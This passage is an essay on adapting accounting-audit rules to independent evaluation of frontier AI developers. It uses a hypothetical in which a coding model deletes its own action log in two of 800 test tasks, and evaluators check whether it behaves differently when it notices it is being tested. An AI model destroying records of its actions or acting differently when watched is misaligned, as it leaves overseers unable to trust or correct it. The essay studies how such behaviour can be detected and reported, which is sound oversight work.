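A better argument for the stronger version is that a disclaimer from an AI evaluator may have no consequences, whereas the SEC's filing rules make a disclaimer harmful to an American listed company. In that case, an AI company with something to hide would prefer a disclaimer to a bad result. If the evaluator responded to a refusal with an adverse finding, refusing would harm the company.

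But it would do so by making the auditor assert something it has not found, much as BDO did when it graded X "Negative" because of gaps in the evidence. The auditor would also have to decide which refusals were unjustified. Some information could help a rival or a thief, and an outsider may be unable to judge how much it would help them.

A regulator, an insurer or a large customer is better placed to punish a refusal. A government department, for example, could decline to buy a system whose developer had received a disclaimer. The auditor would only have to report the refusal accurately.

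METR's May review suggests a middle course for safety claims. A developer that claims its models are safe should have to support the claim. If it withholds that support, the auditor can accurately write that the claim has not been established, which is unfavourable to the claim but doesn't accuse the company of anything.

### One four-week test, three reports

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator for four weeks to test Model M, which writes and runs software. After the model's training has ended, the evaluator writes 800 new tasks in which the model could save time by deleting the log of its actions. The model deletes the log in two of them, or 0.25%. With a sample of this size, the true rate for such tasks could plausibly be as high as 0.9%.

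The evaluator also asks for the training logs to find out whether training rewarded the model for behaving well only when it noticed a test. The developer refuses, citing trade secrets.

An agreed-upon procedures report could look like this:

> **Agreed-upon procedures report on log deletion by Model M**
>
> The developer engaged us and acknowledges that these procedures are appropriate for informing customers how the model behaved in 800 set tasks. We make no representation about whether they are appropriate, and this report may not be suitable for any other purpose. We ran the model once on each task, with the settings in the appendix, and checked whether the log still existed afterwards. It did in 798 tasks, but the model had deleted it in tasks 212 and 640. We then searched the model's written reasoning for the phrases "being tested" and "being evaluated". At least one appeared in 96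 of the 800 tasks, but neither appeared in tasks 212 and 640. We also asked for the training logs, to search them for rewards linked to those phrases. The developer refused, citing trade secrets, so we did not perform the search. This is not an assurance engagement, and we give no opinion or conclusion on the safety of the model. Additional procedures might have revealed other matters.

The second finding can't settle whether the model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, though a reader may suspect so. Even if the deletions had nothing to do with noticing a test, both would have fallen outside those 96 tasks about 77% of the time. The evaluator leaves such reasoning to the reader, who may not do it.

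ISRS 4400 lets the parties drop a procedure without telling anyone. An evaluator of AI should refuse that option and insist on a contract that requires listing every check the developer blocked.

The developer might prefer a sentence that customers can understand, and ask for limited assurance on one narrow claim:

> The developer claims that, under test conditions and with the settings in the appendix, Model M deletes its log in fewer than 1% of tasks of the kind described there. We did substantially less work than reasonable assurance would require. Based on that work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially misstated. We give no conclusion on the model's behaviour in ordinary use, the developer's other models or its safety practices. The developer refused our request for the training logs, which we would have needed to reach a conclusion on ordinary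 use.

The evaluator can reach this conclusion despite the refusal, because the claim is about behaviour under test and the 800 tasks are enough evidence for it. If the developer had claimed that the model rarely deletes its log when customers use it, the training logs could have changed the answer, and the evaluator would have needed other evidence about ordinary use.

The report is honest if the two sides agreed on the narrow claim at the start. But a developer that began with the broad claim, refused to share the logs and then asked for a narrower claim is trying to avoid a disclaimer, much as a company might ask for a review after blocking an audit. The evaluator should refuse the change, or at least tell readers about it.

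A third version would answer what the public probably wants to know:

> The developer engaged us to report on its claim that its AI systems pose a low risk of serious harm. It gave us access to one model for four weeks and refused our request for that model's training logs. We did not examine its other models, its security or how it decides whether to release a model. These matters are fundamental to the claim. We were therefore unable to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, and we do not express a conclusion on the claim.

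This report leaves out the 798 intact logs because, next to a disclaimer, they would suggest that the company had mostly passed. The evaluator can publish them in a separate report with its own title.

An accountant would object that nobody should have accepted the third job on those terms, because four weeks with one model could never support a conclusion on the whole company. An auditor following ISA 210 would have declined it. A disclaimer is the right result when a developer promises broad access and then withdraws it. If the developer never offers such access, the evaluator should call the work a test of one model from the first press release onwards.

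### When the law requires an audit

Nobody requires a developer to give METR or Apollo access. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", so a signatory can keep its pledge by working with evaluators, without an audit.

Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much such a duty achieves depends largely on what happens when a developer denies its auditor access, and older audit laws have produced very different results:

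| Regime | Effect of missing evidence |
| --- | --- |
| American listed companies | A report with a scope qualification does not meet the filing requirement |
| American pension plans before SAS 136 | A disclaimer over certified investments met the filing requirement every year |
| Large platforms in the EU | Refusing access breaks the law, but auditors have withheld conclusions for other reasons without any clear penalty |

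The first row is the best model for AI developers. If a disclaimer counted as a completed audit, a company could meet its legal duty by hiring an auditor and showing it very little evidence. Otherwise, the company would have to supply the evidence or explain to the regulator why it had not.

The accountants' preference for withdrawal would need adjusting, because a developer whose auditor resigned a week before the deadline could say it was looking for a replacement. The auditor should first issue a disclaimer naming the refused evidence, and could then resign. India's rule on publishing a departing auditor's reasons would also be worth copying.

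### Obstacles to importing the rules

The hardest problem is that AI safety has few settled criteria and no accepted idea of materiality. An accountant can say that an error of 5% of profit matters, but it is much harder to say how many deleted logs matter. Even at the low rate of 0.25% in the example, the model would delete about 2,500 logs a day if customers gave it a million such tasks daily. The dispute over Anthropic's early warning threshold shows that experts with deep access can disagree even about whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

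*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors use the developer's published safety policy, any applicable law and industry best practice as criteria. This works for specific promises, such as testing every model for certain abilities before release. It works badly for words like "adequate", as EY's audit of Facebook showed when Meta supplied its own definitions. The proposal's comparison of policies and laws also shows gaps, such as the failure of the California and New York laws to cover emotional dependence on AI.

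The lack of criteria matters a great deal for opinions but less for the rule on agreed-upon procedures, because an evaluator can count deleted logs without deciding how many are acceptable. Until better criteria exist, evaluators can honestly offer findings and narrow conclusions, but seldom an opinion on a whole company. They could start from accounting's approach to materiality and treat a matter as material if knowing about it could reasonably change a regulator's or customer's decision about using the model.

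Another obstacle is that anyone may call themselves an auditor. In 2024 METR chose not to call its work an audit, but a competitor could have sold the same work as one. Brundage and his co-authors propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties. Accreditation would help buyers who look for it, but a developer could still hire an unaccredited evaluator and advertise an "audit". Only a law, or a large customer that insists on accredited auditors, would change that. In the meantime, evaluators can write limits on the word "audit" into their contracts, as Munter advised accountants to do for crypto companies.

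AI evaluators also face no professional discipline. An American audit firm that signs an opinion without enough evidence risks an inspection, a fine or a ban, whereas an AI evaluator risks its reputation, which is a weaker deterrent when readers can't see the evidence. The proposal would create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Congress created the PCAOB only after the Enron scandal, so an AI equivalent may take a long time to establish. A simpler first step would be to let a second evaluator inspect the first one's unredacted files and publish whether it agrees. The proposal also calls for funding to check the quality of audits independently.

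The last obstacle, which weakens the rule on refusals the most, is that an evaluator has more to lose by resigning than an accounting firm does. An accounting firm loses one client among many, while both sides know that an evaluator that stops working with Anthropic or OpenAI loses access to one of the few companies worth evaluating, and the public loses its only outside observer there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts that METR's staff would pass an accountant's independence test, because METR has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

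Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Both have desks and access inside the company, but an AI developer can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

METR's record partly answers Gyges. METR has reported that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that most of the best evidence was redacted, and that the company may have passed its own warning threshold, and it still had access when it published the last two of these findings. But its conclusions about the level of risk were reassuring each time, so it is unknown whether a developer would keep inviting an evaluator that called its models dangerous.

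The threat of lost access is also a reason for evaluators to rely less on withdrawal and more on reporting. An evaluator that stays, lists every request the developer refused, and declines to give a conclusion it cannot support achieves most of the purpose of the accountants' rule. To protect evaluators that do this, developers could agree in advance not to end an engagement because of a disclaimer, and to let the evaluator publish the disclaimer without redactions. OpenAI's contracts already let assessors describe the limits of their assessments. An honest developer would give up very little by adding a clause that protects assessors who do so.
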